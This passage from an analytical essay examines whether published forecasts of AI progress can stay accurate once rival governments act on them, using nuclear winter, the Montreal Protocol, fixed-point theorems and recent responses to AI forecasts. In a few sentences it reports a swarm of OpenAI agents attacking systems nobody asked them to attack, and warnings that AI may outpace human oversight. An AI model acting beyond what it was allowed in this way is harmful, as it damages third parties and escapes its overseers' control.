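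The hawks had a serious argument that if the danger came from burning cities, a country could reduce it by building smaller, more accurate warheads and aiming them at missile silos. The CIA thought that Soviet planners might do the same if they came to believe in nuclear winter, and might also start to consider how easily each target would burn.

A prediction that nuclear war will freeze the planet could be self-defeating in a way that the scientists who made it would not have wanted. Planners who believed it could design a war that produced less smoke, and then be more willing to consider fighting it. Nuclear winter is therefore partly a reflexive forecast, because believing it can change which weapons and targets leaders choose.

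The Pentagon did not adopt the changes the hawks had proposed either. Rueter and Kalil noted that it still wanted missiles with large warheads, such as the MX, and still planned to attack cities. They also listed several notable recent books on strategy that did not discuss nuclear winter. One was the memoir of Caspar Weinberger, who as defence secretary had sent Congress a report on the subject in 1985.

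Lawrence Badash, who wrote a comprehensive history of the episode, came to a similar conclusion. According to Knoblauch (2014), a historian who reviewed the literature, Badash considered nuclear winter plausible but found that it had little effect on policy. Badash also argued that the Reagan administration had used the theory to defend deterrence and even to promote missile defence.

### Gorbachev and the physicists

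The best case for influence concerns the Soviet Union. Rubinson (2014), in *The Global Effects of Nuclear Winter*, argues that historians have been too quick to dismiss the theory, which "resonated on both sides of the Iron Curtain". Among his evidence is the work of dissidents. Vladimir Brodsky and the Moscow Trust Group demonstrated to publicise nuclear winter as a danger to both blocs, and the authorities tried Brodsky for "aggravated hooliganism". Rubinson thinks the government's reluctance to inform its people strengthened a belief that it did not care about them. According to Knoblauch, Rubinson also argues that Congress largely ignored nuclear winter while some Soviet leaders, including Gorbachev, listened.

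Gorbachev had people around him who knew the research. In *Gorbachev's unofficial arms-control advisers*, the American physicist Frank von Hippel (2013) describes working with Velikhov and three colleagues, who led a committee of Soviet scientists against nuclear war. One of them, Sergei Kapitsa, had discussed nuclear winter on American television from Moscow. Velikhov belonged to Gorbachev's "brain trust" before Gorbachev became leader. After the Geneva summit of November 1985, Gorbachev also brought the space scientist Roald Sagdeev into his inner group of advisers.

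In a 1994 interview quoted by the historian Vladislav Zubok in Boston Review, Gorbachev recalled taking control of the nuclear arsenal. He said that a thousandth of it was enough to destroy all life on Earth, and added, "And I knew the report on 'nuclear winter.'" The Soviet Union had roughly 40,000 warheads at the time, so a thousandth would have been about 40. Sagan, the theory's best-known advocate, had suggested that between 500 and 2,000 would be needed to cause a nuclear winter. Gorbachev had either been told of a much greater danger than Sagan described or remembered it that way.

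Other remarks are suggestive. In 1986 Gorbachev told Richard Nixon that the weaker side in an arms race could explode all its weapons on its own territory, which would be suicide and "a slow killing for the adversary". This sounds like nuclear winter, but he said it soon after the Chernobyl accident and may have been thinking of radioactive fallout. His foreign minister, Eduard Shevardnadze, told Zubok in 1999 that leading scientists had warned of nuclear disaster and that the leadership had understood that disarmament was "mandatory".

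These statements are evidence of what Soviet leaders believed, but there is much less evidence that nuclear winter changed what they did. Zubok attributes Gorbachev's disarmament policy mainly to his plans for domestic reform, which required him to stop the arms race. Chernobyl then pushed him further, and Shevardnadze said that it "tore the blindfold from our eyes". Zubok also writes that the Politburo had agreed in the 1970s, before the research on nuclear winter, that nobody could win a nuclear war, and it went on building missiles for years afterwards.

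Even in October 1986, Gorbachev told the Politburo to do everything possible to ensure "the inevitability of our retaliatory strike". He may only have been reassuring the generals. But a leader who fully accepted the nuclear winter theory should have been uneasy about guaranteeing retaliation, since smoke from burning American cities could have drifted over the Soviet Union.

Von Hippel gives Velikhov's group a good deal of credit, but for other things. Its members advised Gorbachev against copying Reagan's missile defence programme, and Velikhov arranged for American seismologists to monitor a Soviet pause in nuclear testing from inside the country, despite objections from some of the Politburo. Von Hippel took part in these events and admits that Soviet reformers were using him to provide foreign support for their proposals, so he is not a neutral witness. Still, anyone who wanted to show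 that scientists had influenced Gorbachev would have had good reason to mention nuclear winter if it had helped persuade him.

The physics that did help was more practical. In July 1986 von Hippel showed Gorbachev a recording from instruments in Norway that had detected the explosion of 500 tons of chemical explosive 4,000 km away in Kazakhstan, despite a simultaneous earthquake in the Pacific. The United States could therefore check for itself whether the Soviet Union had stopped nuclear testing. Neither government could get that sort of information about the other from a climate model.

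Nuclear winter research may well have strengthened convictions that Gorbachev already held, and it gave Soviet and American scientists a reason to meet. Both effects may have mattered, but neither is a case of two governments changing their plans because they trusted the same finding.

### Universities and weapons laboratories

Scientists still disagree about nuclear winter, and Ross finds that their conclusions tend to differ by employer. Scientists at universities and civilian agencies generally conclude that nuclear war would probably cause severe cooling, while those at Los Alamos and Lawrence Livermore, which design American nuclear weapons, think severe cooling unlikely. Most studies find that the whole world would cool if a great deal of soot reached the upper atmosphere, but they differ on whether burning cities would send that much soot so high.

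Ross blames the laboratories' interests. He argues that the weapons they build become harder to justify if even a successful first strike would ruin the attacker's own harvests. He also complains that the laboratories do not collaborate with outside researchers, who learn about their work from conference talks and published papers. But the laboratories' interest in the answer does not prove that their answer is wrong, and Ross accepts that the scientists who raised the alarm were not politically neutral either. Edward Teller of Lawrence Livermore had obvious reasons to dislike Sagan's theory, but his main complaint was that too much remained uncertain. The National Academies committee said something similar about the research four decades later.

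Toon, who co-wrote the 1983 study, also acknowledges that the range of estimates is wide. The notice for his October 2026 lecture at Stanford, CISAC's *The Science of Nuclear Winter* (2026), gives estimates of the deaths in a nuclear war ranging "from none to Earth's population". Toon thinks that environmental change and social breakdown could kill ten times as many people as the explosions, but that the environmental effects are hard to predict.

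A Russian official who read this literature could cite American government scientists in support of either conclusion. In one respect, though, the dispute should be easier to settle than most arguments about AI timelines, because researchers can measure large fires, including how high the smoke rises, and use the results to improve their models.

### The United Nations panel

In 2024 Ireland and New Zealand proposed that the United Nations commission its first study since 1988 of the effects of nuclear war. A General Assembly committee approved the plan by 144 votes to 3, with 30 abstentions, according to the United Nations. France, Russia and the United Kingdom voted against it, and the United States abstained. Diaz-Maurin (2024) reported in *UN to conduct new study of the broad impacts of nuclear war* that China was the only nuclear power in favour. The General Assembly adopted the resolution,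 *Nuclear war effects and scientific research* (2024), in December by 136 votes to 3, with 29 abstentions.

Britain voted against a UN panel on nuclear war, but it did not dispute the science. The Foreign Office argued that the "devastating consequences" of nuclear war were already well known, according to The Guardian's *UK says it voted against UN nuclear war panel*. UNA-UK, a campaign group that supports the UN, adds that the government did not think the panel would bring the world closer to nuclear disarmament. A joint AI forecast could meet the same objection, since a government may accept a finding but see no benefit in having an international body repeat it.

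The United Nations' *Secretary-General Announces Members of Independent Scientific Panel on Effects of Nuclear War* lists 21 members, who serve as individuals and do not represent their governments. They include Manvendra Dubey of Los Alamos and Zhao Wuwen of the China Academy of Engineering Physics, which develops China's nuclear weapons. Stenchikov, who worked with Aleksandrov on the Soviet model in 1983, is also a member, but he is now an emeritus professor in Saudi Arabia, and no member works at a Russian institution.

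Dubey has doubted whether other countries would take such research seriously. Ross quotes him telling the National Academies committee in 2023 that the United States was open-minded and "science-driven" but that "other nations aren't". Dubey seems to have worried that fear of the climate effects would restrain Americans but not their adversaries. Ross replies that Gorbachev took nuclear winter more seriously than Reagan did, and that China voted for the new study while the United States abstained. This dispute would remain even if every scientist agreed about the soot, because it is about whether the other side would believe the finding and act on it.

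The panel plans to report by autumn 2027. Its co-deputy chair, Masao Tomonaga, a doctor who survived the bombing of Nagasaki, told reporters that the panel hoped to influence nuclear states by showing "that a nuclear war would annihilate the human race", according to The Japan Times. The National Academies committee claimed far less, and a government that had voted against the panel could quote Tomonaga as proof that the panel's members had decided on their answer in advance. Pugwash's *The Effects of a Nuclear War* (2026), a collection of papers from a workshop in Stockholm, calls for a parallel effort to get such findings into policy. The workshop's organisers evidently do not expect a scientific report alone to change governments' plans.

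### Ozone and climate

The Montreal Protocol, the agreement to protect the ozone layer, is a stronger precedent. The United States and the Soviet Union both joined in the late 1980s, and every member of the United Nations has since ratified it. Governments came to expect each other to stop making the gases that destroy ozone, but a shared belief in the chemistry was not their only reason. The treaty restricted trade in the gases with countries that stayed outside it, so joining was in most countries' interest. Chemical companies were also developing substitutes.

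Governments could also check on one another without relying on self-reporting, because scientists can measure the gases in the air. In 2018 researchers reported that emissions of one banned gas, CFC-11, had been rising for several years. In 2019 another team traced much of the increase to eastern China, and emissions soon fell again.

Rival governments have accepted the main climate findings just as openly, but with less effect on what they expect of each other. Officials from the United States, China, Russia, Saudi Arabia and other countries approve the summaries of IPCC reports line by line, so each government can see that the others accept the text. But a government can accept the findings without accepting what other countries want to do about them. In December 2018, two months after approving the summary of a report on 1.5°C of warming, the United States, Russia and Saudi Arabia joined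 Kuwait in refusing to let a UN climate conference "welcome" that report.

These governments also could not learn from the shared findings how much each of them would emit. In 1997 the US Senate voted 95 to 0 against joining any climate treaty that did not also commit developing countries, which included China, to limits. Barack Obama and Xi Jinping announced national targets together in 2014, and each side learned something about the other's plans, but the United States has since left the Paris climate agreement twice. Scientists' estimate of the warming from each tonne of carbon dioxide hardly changed over the same years, and a Chinese official could not have used it to predict what the next American president would do.

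## Whether a published forecast can stay true once people act on it

Two governments that shared a forecast of AI progress would both respond to it, so they would need a forecast that stays accurate after they do. Whether one exists is partly a mathematical question. Economists worked on this question in the 1950s, largely in reply to Morgenstern, and computer scientists have recently taken it up.

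Suppose a panel publishes a forecast that AI will reach some milestone in *x* months, and everybody believes it. People act on the forecast, which may change when the milestone arrives. The response function *R* gives the actual number of months for each forecast the panel might publish. For example, *R*(24) = 48 means the milestone would take 48 months if everybody expected it in 24. A forecast comes true if *R*(*x*) = *x*. Such a forecast is a fixed point of *R*, or a consistent forecast.

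If nobody can alter the outcome, *R* is the same number whatever the panel publishes. Halley's comet returns on the same date whatever date astronomers predict, so the actual return date is the only consistent forecast. For AI progress, the outcome may be different for each number the panel could publish.

### Where the curve meets the diagonal

Grunberg and Modigliani (1954), in *The Predictability of Social Events*, proved that at least one consistent forecast exists if the outcome lies between a lower and an upper limit and *R* is continuous, meaning its graph has no jumps.

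A graph shows why. The horizontal axis is the published forecast and the vertical axis is the actual outcome, both running from 12 to 60 months. Forecasts that come true lie on the diagonal, where the two are equal. The outcome is never below 12 or above 60, so the curve starts on or above the diagonal and ends on or below it. If the curve has no gaps, it must meet the diagonal somewhere. In symbols, *R*(*x*) − *x* is at least zero when *x* = 12 and at most zero when *x* = 60, so it must equal zero somewhere in that range. For forecasts of several quantities at once, Brouwer's fixed-point theorem gives the same result.

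The argument depends on the limits as well as the continuity. If every forecast made people complacent enough to delay the milestone by six months, then *R*(*x*) = *x* + 6, the curve would never meet the diagonal, and no published forecast would come true. An AI milestone might never arrive, so a real panel could not be sure of an upper limit. It could avoid the problem by forecasting the chance that the milestone arrives within five years, which always lies between 0 and 100%.

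Herbert Simon, a political scientist and economist, applied the same argument to elections in 1954. A published forecast may help the leading candidate, if voters like to back a winner, or hurt that candidate, if they sympathise with the underdog. Suppose a candidate would get 55% of the vote with no forecast, and loses a fifth of a point for every point the published forecast is above 50%. The candidate gets 54% if the pollster publishes 55%, and 54.2% if the pollster publishes 54%. The pollster will be right by publishing about 54.17%.

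Roger Buck thought that the pollster would have to find this number by trial and error, and that the method would work only if the successive corrections converged. Grunberg and Modigliani (1965), in *Reflexive Prediction*, replied that Buck had misunderstood the theorem. A forecaster who knows *R* can solve the equation and publish the answer the first time. They also thought a forecaster would usually know *R*, because anyone who can predict an outcome privately must already understand how people form expectations and act on them, and so can work out how people would react to a published number.

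### A milestone 12 to 60 months away

The table gives three invented response functions for an AI milestone that must arrive between 12 and 60 months from now. Bold type marks the consistent forecasts.

| Published forecast (months) | Outcome if governments slow development gradually | Outcome if investors follow the forecast | Outcome if governments slow development below a threshold |
|---|---|---|---|
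| 12 | 54 | 20 | 48 |
| 20 | 50 | **20** | 48 |
| 30 | 45 | 20 | 48 |
| 35 | 42.5 | **35** | 48 |
| 36 | 42 | 38 | 24 |
| 40 | **40** | 50 | 24 |
| 50 | 35 | **50** | 24 |
| 60 | 30 | 50 | 24 |

In the gradual case, governments become more cautious the sooner they expect the milestone, and *R*(*x*) = 60 − 0.5*x*. Setting this equal to *x* gives 1.5*x* = 60, so the only consistent forecast is 40. A panel that did not know the formula could still approach 40 by using each outcome as its next forecast, if it had enough attempts. Starting from 24, it would see outcomes of 48, then 36, 42, 39 and 40.5. This works because governments react fairly weakly. If they reacted three times as strongly around 40, a forecast of 42 would produce 37, a forecast of 37 would produce 44.5, and each new forecast would be further from 40. A forecast of 40 would still be consistent, but a panel would probably have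 to calculate it in advance to find it.

The calculation also depends on how much people believe the panel. Suppose everybody expected the milestone in 30 months before the panel reported, and a forecast of 40 moves them only halfway, to 35. The milestone then arrives after 42.5 months. To be right, the panel should have published a forecast of 42 months. Palacio-Vera (2023), in *A reconsideration of the theory of social predictions*, makes this objection to Grunberg and Modigliani. The consistent forecast is different for each level of belief, and forecasters may never learn enough about *R* to find the right one.

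Palacio-Vera's partial answer is a model in which people revise their expectations after each mistake. If enough of them do the opposite of what they expect others to do, like drivers avoiding a road they think will be busy, the outcome can settle at a value that does not depend on what people first believed. Forecasters who predict that value can be right without knowing how far people trust them. But the outcome has to settle before conditions change, and people need several rounds to learn.

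### When several forecasts would come true

In the investors' case, the arrival time moves in the same direction as the forecast. A forecast of 30 months or less attracts money and the milestone arrives in 20 months, while a forecast of 40 months or more sends the money elsewhere and the milestone takes 50. Between those two forecasts, the arrival time rises linearly from 20 to 50 months. Sarma and colleagues describe both reactions. They think pessimistic forecasts may slow AI by reducing investment or making people complacent.

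Here 20, 35 and 50 months are all consistent forecasts, but 35 is unstable. If people come to expect 36 months instead, the milestone is on course for 38. If they notice this and expect 38, it moves to 44, and then to 50. In the same way, a slip to 34 leads to 32, 26 and then 20. A panel that published 35 could be right only if nothing disturbed expectations before the milestone arrived.

The other two forecasts are stable. As with the choice between two-year and three-year roadmaps for chips, either would come true if published, and better evidence about the technology would not show which to choose. The panel would get a perfect score for accuracy either way, but its choice would help decide whether the world got an extra two and a half years to prepare.

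Palacio-Vera finds something similar when everybody copies what they expect others to do, as depositors do in a bank run. A private forecast is then generally impossible, because the outcome depends on what people happen to expect. A public forecast that everybody believes can still succeed, because people then expect what it predicts. Publication can therefore make an accurate forecast possible, whereas the usual worry is that it makes a forecast wrong. If the panel knew that people would only half believe its forecast, it could even publish a number it knew to be false and privately predict the true result.

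Expectations that look settled may also change suddenly. *Non-Equilibrium Economics* (2026) describes a model by Bouchaud and Farmer in which the chance of an event follows an S-shaped curve as average belief in it rises, rather like the investors' case. People learn from what happens but forget the past at a rate λ, and occasionally someone makes a mistake or a newcomer arrives with random beliefs. Average belief appears to settle at one of the consistent values, but it abruptly reverses at a rate of roughly λ*e*<sup>−*A*/λ</sup>, where *A* is a constant. If *A* is 1, halving λ from 0.2 to 0.1 makes reversals about 300 times rarer but never rules them out. Two governments could therefore see expectations stay close to 50 months for years and wrongly conclude that a forecast had anchored them.

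A panel could publish all the consistent values instead of choosing one. *Unbiased Canonical Set-Valued Oracles Via Lattice Theory* (2026) proposes forecasts of this kind, partly because a forecaster who gives a single answer can pick whichever self-fulfilling one suits it. In the investors' case, the panel would announce that the milestone will take 20, 35 or 50 months, depending on what people expect. That would be accurate, but rivals who wanted to know how long they had would learn little except that the answer depended on their own expectations.

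### When no forecast would come true

In the threshold case, governments slow development if the forecast is under 36 months and otherwise leave it alone, much like the government that would license large AI projects only if its official forecast was early enough. Development takes 48 months if governments slow it and 24 if they don't. The graph of *R* jumps from above the diagonal to below it without touching it, so every forecast is wrong by at least 12 months.

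The panel could still truthfully say that the milestone will take 48 months if governments slow development and 24 if they do not. *Conditional Forecasts and Proper Scoring Rules for Reliable and Accurate Performative Predictions* (2025) recommends such conditional forecasts as a way out of this dilemma. But the forecast affects which condition occurs and, as with the year-2000 repairs, nobody can observe what would have happened under the other.

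The forecast can also stay true if the panel publishes a set of values, such as "either 24 or 48 months." If a government acted on the 24-month figure, the milestone would take 48 months, and if it acted on the 48-month figure, the milestone would take 24. Both outcomes are in the set. *Unbiased Canonical Set-Valued Oracles Via Lattice Theory* proves that a consistent set always exists, even when *R* jumps. But a set that includes both 24 and 48 months would do little to anchor two rivals' expectations.

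### How often reactions jump

Critics have long objected that real reactions are not continuous. Harel repeats an argument about small electorates. A town with ten voters can give a candidate 0%, 10% or 20%, but never 25%, so a continuous curve cannot describe the result. Newspapers round their forecasts, and most readers would treat 42.8752% as 43%. Øfsti and Østerberg (1982), in *Self-defeating predictions and the fixed-point theorem*, concluded that Simon's use of Brouwer's theorem was misplaced and that his argument rested on assumptions about society. The cosmologist John Barrow wrote in a 1998 letter that the theorem "simply cannot be applied to discrete systems like choices", in reply to the economist Steven Durlauf, who had said that this criticism missed the point.

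Durlauf had reason to be unimpressed, at least where each step is small. In an election with ten million voters, one vote changes the result by 0.00001 percentage points, and no pollster needs more precision than that. Rounding also does little harm if people react gradually. Suppose *R*(*x*) = 61 − 0.5*x*, so the consistent forecast is 40⅔ months. A panel that publishes only whole months would say 41, and the milestone would arrive after 40.5 months.

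Barrow's objection is more serious when a few people make large yes-or-no choices. For example, a government either requires a licence for large AI projects or does not. If the decision depends on an official threshold, a small difference between forecasts can lead to a large difference in policy. The threshold case is therefore at least as realistic as the gradual one.

Replacing the jump with a steep slope would satisfy the theorem but would not help the panel much. Suppose governments slow development fully if the forecast is 35 months, not at all if it is 37, and partly in between, so that the outcome falls in a straight line from 48 months to 24. The curve now crosses the diagonal at 36 months, which is a consistent forecast. But if the panel publishes 36.5, only half a month higher, the milestone arrives after 30 months and the forecast is off by six and a half.

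Uncertainty can also smooth the curve. If the panel thinks the governments' threshold is equally likely to be anywhere from 30 to 42 months, a forecast of *x* months in that range leads to an average outcome of 108 − 2*x*, which equals *x* at 36. The panel could publish 36 and be right on average, though the actual outcome would still be either 24 or 48 months.

In a model of markets under uncertainty, Jordan's *On the predictability of economic events* (1980) shows that a statistically correct public prediction may not exist, even in an otherwise well-behaved economy, unless the forecaster bases it on a very narrow class of data. A joint AI forecast would probably draw on chip sales, test results, company budgets and much else. The result does not transfer directly, because the AI race is between a few governments and companies, but it is a reason not to assume that gathering more data will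 make a consistent forecast possible.

### Accurate on average and wrong every time

A forecaster can handle sudden jumps in how people react by randomising the forecast. In *Revisiting the Predictability of Performative, Social Events*, Perdomo (2025) proved that calibrated forecasts can always be found, however people react, provided that the outcome is bounded. Earlier methods mostly assumed that reactions change smoothly with the forecast. Perdomo points out that this excludes ordinary cases, such as school counsellors who give extra attention to every student whose predicted chance of success falls below a fixed threshold.

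Calibration here means that the errors average nearly zero, both overall and when weighted according to the forecast. If *x* is the forecast and *y* the outcome, a checker multiplies each error, *y* − *x*, by a weight *c*(*x*) and averages the results. Setting every weight to 1 gives the average error. Other weights can reveal patterns, such as long forecasts tending to be too long and short ones too short.

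The forecaster finds calibrated forecasts over many rounds. In each round, it checks whether outcomes were higher or lower than predicted for earlier forecasts close to the one it is considering. It then chooses a number at which those past errors roughly cancel. After the last round, it randomly picks one of the rules it used and forecasts with that rule. *In Defense of Defensive Forecasting* (2025), a survey of such methods, describes them as ways to correct past mistakes rather than attempts to predict the future.

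In the threshold case, a forecast of 36 months produces an outcome of 24, and a forecast just under 36 produces 48. The forecaster lowers the forecast after the first result and raises it after the second, so it publishes 36 about half the time and a slightly lower number, such as 35.9, the other half. The outcomes then average 36, and the forecasts average almost exactly the same, with a closer match as the lower number approaches 36. But each individual forecast is wrong by about a year.

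Statisticians often judge forecasts by their average squared error, which here is about 12<sup>2</sup>, or 144. The outcomes vary around their own average by exactly that much, so the forecasts explain none of the variation. They would pass any check whose weights changed smoothly with the forecast, because such a check gives 36 and 35.9 nearly the same weight. But development takes 24 months whenever the panel publishes 36, and 48 whenever it publishes 35.9. A reader who noticed this could predict the development time perfectly from the forecast, though not for the reason the panel gave.

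The governments would also have to let the panel's coin toss set their policy, slowing development after one result but not the other. It is hard to imagine either Washington or Beijing agreeing to this once it understood the procedure.

Perdomo reaches a similar conclusion about the value of such forecasts from a different example. In it, an event's true chance is one percentage point above the forecast if the forecast is 50% or less, and one point below it otherwise. No single forecast can match the chance it produces. A forecaster who randomizes between 50% and a number just above it is calibrated, but has almost the largest squared error possible. A forecaster who always announced 100% would make the event happen 99% of the time, and people could plan around that forecast despite the small error. Perdomo concludes that good forecasters in these situations need to steer outcomes as well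 as match them. That is reasonable advice for a hospital that wants to prevent heart disease, but rival governments would first have to agree on which outcome the forecaster should steer toward.

A calibrated forecast can be uninformative even when nobody reacts to it. In a town where it rains every other day, a forecaster who gives a 50% chance of rain each morning is perfectly calibrated but doesn't help anyone decide whether to take an umbrella. *Predictions as statements and decisions* calls forecasts that always give even odds "well calibrated but rather poor". Methods that correct past errors often have this weakness. According to *A Unifying Perspective on Probabilities as Model Predictions* (2026), they tend to converge on an event's average past rate. If forecasters divide cases into finer groups, they are still mostly predicting each group's average.

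### One milestone and many trials

School counsellors may have predictions for hundreds of students every year, and can check them within a few years. But an AI milestone is reached only once, so the panel has no earlier cases it can use to correct its mistakes.

For the simplest check, in which every weight is 1, Perdomo's guarantee limits the average error to about 380/√*n* months after *n* rounds, with 95% confidence and a 48-month range of outcomes. The panel would need 63 rounds before this limit fell below the 48-month range, and about 145,000 to bring it down to one month. These are worst-case figures, and an easy problem would need far fewer rounds. However many rounds the panel ran, the guarantee would cover only the average error, not the error on the next outcome.

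Practising on events that repeat, such as quarterly spending on chips or scores on new tests, could help forecasters learn how companies and governments generally respond to forecasts. But Perdomo's result about new forecasts assumes that people react the same way each time. A government that had ignored many forecasts of test scores might still call an emergency meeting about one that predicted AI able to run its own research.

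Under the older theorems, a panel that knew *R* could solve for a consistent forecast before the event, without repeated trials. But most forecasters would learn *R* through repeated trials. A panel that publishes a forecast of 40 months and sees the milestone arrive after 42 learns that *R*(40) = 42, but not when the milestone would have arrived if it had published 30.

### What the theorems assume about belief

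The mathematics addresses the third of the three tests for anchoring expectations, whether the forecast stays sound once both sides act on it, but settles only whether this is possible. Grunberg and Modigliani showed that it is possible when the outcome has limits and people's reactions don't jump as the forecast changes, so Morgenstern was wrong to think that accepting a forecast always makes it false. The threshold case shows that it is not always possible. We need evidence about how governments and companies behave to decide which result applies to a particular AI forecast.

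The theorems take a given level of belief in the forecast as an assumption, so they do not show that anybody will believe it. In the gradual case, the correct forecast was 40 months if everybody accepted it and 42 if everybody moved only halfway towards it. A panel that could not tell whether Beijing and Washington would accept its number could not be sure which number to publish.

The calculation also doesn't test whether each side knows what the other believes, although this can change the result. Suppose both governments in the investors' case privately accept a forecast of 50 months, but each thinks the other expects 20 and is already racing. Each then races to avoid falling behind, investment surges, and the milestone arrives in 20 months. The forecast of 50 was consistent and both governments believed it, but it failed because neither knew the other believed it.

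## How AI developers, investors and governments have responded to forecasts

Nobody has measured a response function for AI forecasts. The evidence consists of a few experiments and a few public cases in which somebody may have read a forecast, cited it, or acted differently because of it. The last is the hardest to show, because forecasts tend to get more alarming when AI is improving quickly, and a government may be reacting to the improvement rather than to the forecast.

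| Who may have responded | Forecast | What the public evidence shows |
|---|---|---|
| JD Vance, US vice-president | *AI 2027* | Read it and mentioned it |
| A commission that advises the US Congress | *Situational Awareness* | Recommended a similar policy |
| Investors in a fund run by its author | *Situational Awareness* | Probably acted on it |
| Anthropic | Its own | Cited it and partly acted on it |
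| Andy Burnham, British prime minister | Warnings from officials and AI companies | Cited them and acted |
| The Chinese government | American forecasts | Very little |

### Readers in Washington

In May 2025 Vance told the *New York Times* columnist Ross Douthat that he had read the work of Daniel Kokotajlo, the lead author of *AI 2027*. Douthat asked whether the United States could pause if AI seemed to be getting out of control. Vance said he didn't know, because China might not pause. Some people who had hoped the scenario would slow the race thought his answer showed it had failed. Others thought it remarkable that a vice-president would discuss a pause at all.

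Vance may now worry about AI in a way he did not before, but his support for racing does not seem to have changed since he read *AI 2027*. In February 2025, two months before the scenario came out, he told a summit in Paris that hand-wringing about safety would not win the AI future. Blaze Media's *Full pedal to the metal* reports a later radio interview in which he said that the race to maintain American dominance would be critical.

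In *Situational Awareness*, a long essay published in June 2024, the former OpenAI researcher Leopold Aschenbrenner argued that AGI by 2027 was plausible and predicted that the US government would start its own AGI project by 2027 or 2028. That November the US-China Economic and Security Review Commission recommended that Congress fund an AGI programme like the Manhattan Project, which built the first atomic bombs. The timing suggests that the essay may have influenced the recommendation, but the commission's job is to assess risks from China, and it could have reached the idea without him. The Trump administration also invoked the Manhattan Project when it launched its Genesis Mission in 2025, but that programme's main purpose is to apply AI to scientific research.

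Investors responded more clearly. Aschenbrenner started a hedge fund named after the essay, and by mid-2025 it managed more than $1.5 billion, according to the *Wall Street Journal*. Such a young fund manager would have been very unlikely to raise that much without the forecast. Still, buying shares from other investors gives AI companies no new money, although higher share prices make it cheaper for them to raise it.

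### Anthropic's date for powerful AI

Anthropic told the White House in March 2025 that it expected "powerful AI" in late 2026 or early 2027. It used the term to mean systems that match or exceed Nobel Prize winners in most fields. It cited this forecast in arguing for government action, including a national target of 50 gigawatts of new electricity supply for AI by 2027.

Redwood Research's *What's up with Anthropic predicting AGI by early 2027?*, written in late 2025, set out a way to check Anthropic's prediction. The prediction would be wrong if, by the start of July 2027, AI clearly could not automate AI research, remote scientific work or most remote white-collar jobs. Redwood Research assumed that Anthropic thought this level of AI was about 50% likely by then. Redwood Research itself estimated about 6%, mainly because the METR trend implied a time horizon of only 16 hours by the end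 of 2026.

Progress has been faster than that trend, since public models had reached up to 27 hours by November. But Redwood Research also worked out the intermediate steps needed for Anthropic to be right, which include AI fully automating research engineering by December 2026. According to ai-monitor's *#waskannschonpassieren* (2026), Anthropic says that AI leads 26% of its research and development under human supervision, up from less than 1% in February. That is a rapid rise but still well short of full automation.

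### Why Anthropic delayed its next model

In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei (2026) gave two reasons for slowing down in September. AI had been advancing "drastically faster" since about the summer, mainly because AI was helping to build its successors. A swarm of OpenAI's agents had also attacked computer systems that nobody had asked them to attack. Amodei worried that within 6 to 12 months a similar swarm could take over the entire internet with a network of hijacked computers and cause hundreds of billions of dollars in damage.

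In November, Anthropic's CEO announced that the company would delay its next pretraining run until January. According to the announcement, as quoted by StanislavKrym, the company delayed the run because it had decided to require better alignment and security than it had at the time. Anthropic wanted to make the model's weights, the numbers that determine its behaviour, harder to steal. *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay* (Lotz, 2026) reports that no security incident prompted the delay and that Anthropic would extend it if necessary.

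A forecast probably influenced this decision, but that forecast was largely Anthropic's own. Amodei could see how much of the company's research was being done by AI, so a published forecast would have told him little that was new. The delay also fits his view, set out in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026), that people can change the size of the risk. He rejects the idea that building AI is like rolling dice with a fixed chance of disaster.

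Other pressures could have contributed. The September essay appeared days after an employee quit over safety concerns, according to the *New York Times* report quoted in Slashdot's *Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei Calls For AI Slowdown* (2026). The November essay came less than two weeks after Anthropic's stock market debut and also proposed new legislation. One commenter on StanislavKrym's post wondered whether Anthropic had just finished pretraining some models and would have spent the six weeks on later stages of training anyway. Another replied that an insider would probably expose such a trick. Outsiders cannot settle this without knowing the original schedule. Forecasters at the AI Futures Project think the delay will barely slow AI.

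### London and Beijing

The British case is the best documented. Burnham spoke to Amodei and to Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind on Saturday 28 November, and his government's AI Security Institute wrote to him the next day. On Monday he told a parliamentary committee that AI might soon be able to improve itself with little or no human involvement. *We need to draw a line in the sand* (Prime Minister's Office, 2026) attributes this view to his conversations with the institute and the heads of AI companies. He announced a Cabinet committee on AI, which he will chair, and said that Britain would use its presidency of the G20 group of large economies to seek an agreement on keeping humans in control.

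The warning gave no date and relied heavily on measurements of what was already happening. OpenAI reported that its average researcher directed nearly six eight-hour days of work by AI agents for each day of their own, up from half a day at the start of the year. The institute's director and research director wrote that there was "no reliable evidence" that current safety techniques would work for more capable systems (Faisal, 2026, *UK Warns AI Is Outpacing Human Oversight*). On the day the government published the letter, the AI Security Institute's *Technical primer* stated that it was uncertain how far and how fast the automation of AI research would go, and that progress could slow.

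Burnham's announcements therefore look like a response to expert advice, but the advice was only partly a forecast. He also had a more immediate reason to act, because a cyberattack had hit the work and pensions ministry the week before. He told the committee there was evidence that AI had assisted the attack, as The Straits Times' *Britain’s Burnham warns AI could outpace human control, calls for global action* (2026) reports. Some of the policies he listed were older, including an additional £500 million that the Budget had already provided for testing AI and improving cyber defences.

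There is much less evidence for China. The notes to *Nathan Goes to China #3*, an episode of the American podcast The Cognitive Revolution, mention a guest who thinks that *AI 2027* and *Situational Awareness* "hyperstition the race", meaning that they help bring about the race they describe. This is one person's opinion, and it may be right, but it does not identify a Chinese decision that either text changed. China's "AI Plus" plan of August 2025 set targets for how widely people should use AI by 2027 and 2030, but none for AGI. The plan gives no sign that Beijing had adopted the American forecasters' dates, although governments do not publish everything they plan.

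China has agreed to some cooperation, and Amodei's November essay welcomes American steps to set up a hotline with China for reporting AI incidents. Those steps may not be a response to forecasts, since OpenAI's swarm had attacked outside systems not long before, and officials could have seen from that alone that a hotline would be useful.

### Whether spending follows forecasts or revenue

Data centres are the most expensive thing that anyone builds because of beliefs about AI. Forecasts matter here because companies can commit to spending far more than their current revenue would cover. In November 2025 OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said the company had commitments of about $1.4 trillion over eight years and would end the year with annualised revenue above $20 billion. The commitments average $175 billion a year, almost nine times that revenue. OpenAI could pay for them only if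 it grew enormously or others kept lending and investing.

In a September 2025 interview, Mark Zuckerberg, the head of Meta, said that misspending a couple of hundred billion dollars would be very unfortunate, but that he saw a greater risk in building on the assumption that superintelligence would arrive in five years if it then arrived in three.

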